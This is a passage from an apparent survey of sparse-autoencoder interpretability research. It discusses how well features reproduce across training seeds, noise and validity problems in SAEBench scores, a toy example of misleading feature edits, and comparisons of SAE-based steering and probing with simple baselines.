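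These figures may overstate how well the features would reproduce from a new seed. Two of the paper's three example pairs have the same index in both dictionaries, which would be very unlikely unless the runs had started from the same random weights. Korznikov and colleagues found that decoder directions stay near their starting points early in training, so a shared start would make two runs look more alike. But the paper doesn't show how well two SAEs trained on 500 million tokens agree, so 28.9% may be closer to the achievable maximum than it looks. According to Chanin's summary, Paulo and Belrose had earlier found that only about 30% of features recurred across seeds.

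Other SAEs agree much better. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) measured both R² and the average similarity of matched features across seeds on Pythia-160M, with about 32 active features:

| Type of SAE | R² | Similarity across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| TopK | 0.90 | 0.78 |
| BatchTopK | 0.91 | 0.78 |
| Matryoshka | 0.90 | 0.67 |
| Matching pursuit | 0.96 | 0.51 |

The type with the best reconstruction had the least reproducible features, and the one with the worst had the most reproducible.

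Features that differ between seeds aren't necessarily noise. Ghosh and colleagues cite work by Gerasimov and colleagues in which the unstable features contributed little to reconstruction and lay in small subspaces that recurred across seeds. Two SAEs may thus learn different axes for the same plane, in which case a claim about the plane could hold even though a claim about either axis would not. Agreement between seeds doesn't prove that a feature is correct either, since every SAE might learn the same merged "animal and dog" feature.

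### How reliable are the benchmark scores?

Chanin's audit concludes that two of the scores in SAEBench shouldn't be used at all. Targeted Probe Perturbation (TPP) removes the N features most important for recognising one class, such as a profession, and checks whether the other classes can still be recognised. Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR) starts with a classifier that has learned to rely on an irrelevant attribute, such as gender, and measures how much of this bias disappears when the N features linked to the attribute are removed.

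SCR and TPP both failed two basic tests. The first was whether they improve as an SAE trains. At N = 500, both fell during training, which would imply that an untrained SAE is better. SCR also fell at its standard setting, N = 10, for two of four SAEs. The second test used artificial data with known features to check whether the scores track how well an SAE recovers those features. At N = 10, TPP had almost no correlation with recovery (−0.03). SCR had a positive correlation at N = 10 (0.65) but a negative one at N = 500 (−0.64), and even at N = 10 it ranked a perfect dictionary below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs.

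Chanin also ran each evaluation five times on one unchanged SAE, so any variation had to come from the evaluation itself:

| Score | Average | Standard deviation as a share of the average | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probing, 113 datasets, 5 features | 0.800 | 0.2% | 0.008 |
| RAVEL (disentangle) | 0.706 | 0.2% | 0.004 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.5% | 0.016 |
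| Probing, 5 datasets, 1 feature | 0.722 | 1.2% | 0.035 |
| SCR, N = 10 | 0.174 | 4.4% | 0.031 |
| TPP, N = 50 | 0.094 | 23% | 0.083 |

The last column is for comparing two SAEs that were each evaluated once. On TPP with N = 50, one SAE would have to score almost twice as high as the other for the difference to be meaningful. At N = 10, TPP's variation was 39%.

This noise also affects the random-baseline results. Korznikov and colleagues based their interpretability scores on a single run with 200 features per SAE. With that many features, Chanin's scores had a standard deviation of about 0.01. A gap of 0.02 between the trained SAE and the random baseline is therefore too small to show either that the trained SAE is better or that the two are equal.

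The audit's tests on known features use only one family of artificial data, and SCR's correlation with recovery ranged from 0.90 to −0.10 when Chanin varied those data. Probing accuracy tracked recovery fairly well on the artificial data, but it can get too close to its maximum to distinguish between SAEs. When the classifier could use 16 features, almost every SAE detected single true features with over 99% accuracy, although the SAEs' recovery scores differed widely.

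### A successful edit can use the wrong route

Editing a feature can suggest that it plays a role it doesn't, even if the feature is real. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample from Makelov and colleagues. A made-up model with two coordinates can illustrate it. The first coordinate is 1 for positive reviews and −1 for negative ones, but later layers ignore it. The second is always 0 in normal use, although changing it would change the answer.

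Suppose a researcher studies the direction (0.71, 0.71). It separates the two kinds of review perfectly, because positive reviews, at (1, 0), have a value of 0.71 along it and negative reviews, at (−1, 0), have −0.71. The researcher changes a positive review's value along this direction to that of a negative one, which adds (−1, −1) to the activation and makes it (0, −1). The second coordinate has moved from 0 to −1, and the answer changes.

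The direction predicts sentiment and editing it controls the answer, but the unedited model never uses it to produce the answer. Adding the reconstruction error back wouldn't reveal this, because the error in this example is zero. Editing each coordinate separately would, because changing the first has no effect on the answer and the second never varies in real activations.

### Claims that need less evidence

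A dictionary that fails these tests can still be useful for modest purposes, such as generating hypotheses. If a feature suggests that a model relies on the word "wait" to recognise reasoning, a researcher can remove the word from the texts and see whether the model's behaviour changes. That test doesn't use the dictionary, so a bad feature may waste time but won't make the conclusion wrong. However, the SAEs in the synthetic tests missed most rare features, so failing to find a feature is weak evidence that the model lacks it.

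Control is another such use. If adding a feature's direction reliably makes a model answer in French without making its answers worse, the method works whether or not the model uses that feature to choose a language. Lamsiyah and colleagues make the same point and say that a claim of control requires comparisons with other methods, checks for side effects, and tests of whether the effect holds in other conditions.

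Simple methods are often hard to beat with SAE features. To steer a model towards a language, a researcher can take the average activation on text in that language, subtract the average on other text, and add the result. In one benchmark that the survey discusses, this method scored 84.5 on raw activations and 42.3 on SAE features. The two versions used different layers, so the SAE may not account for the whole gap. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* tested SAE features for detecting concepts under difficult conditions, including scarce data and wrong labels, where good features should help most. According to Chanin's summary, the SAE features did worse than ordinary logistic regression.

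These comparisons favour the simple methods partly because the researcher already knew what to look for. Someone has to think of French before averaging French texts, whereas an SAE can reveal a concept that nobody had thought to label. A fair test of that advantage would count how many hypotheses suggested by SAE features hold up in independent experiments, and compare that with how many hold up when researchers spend the same amount of time reading the same texts or clustering the raw activations.
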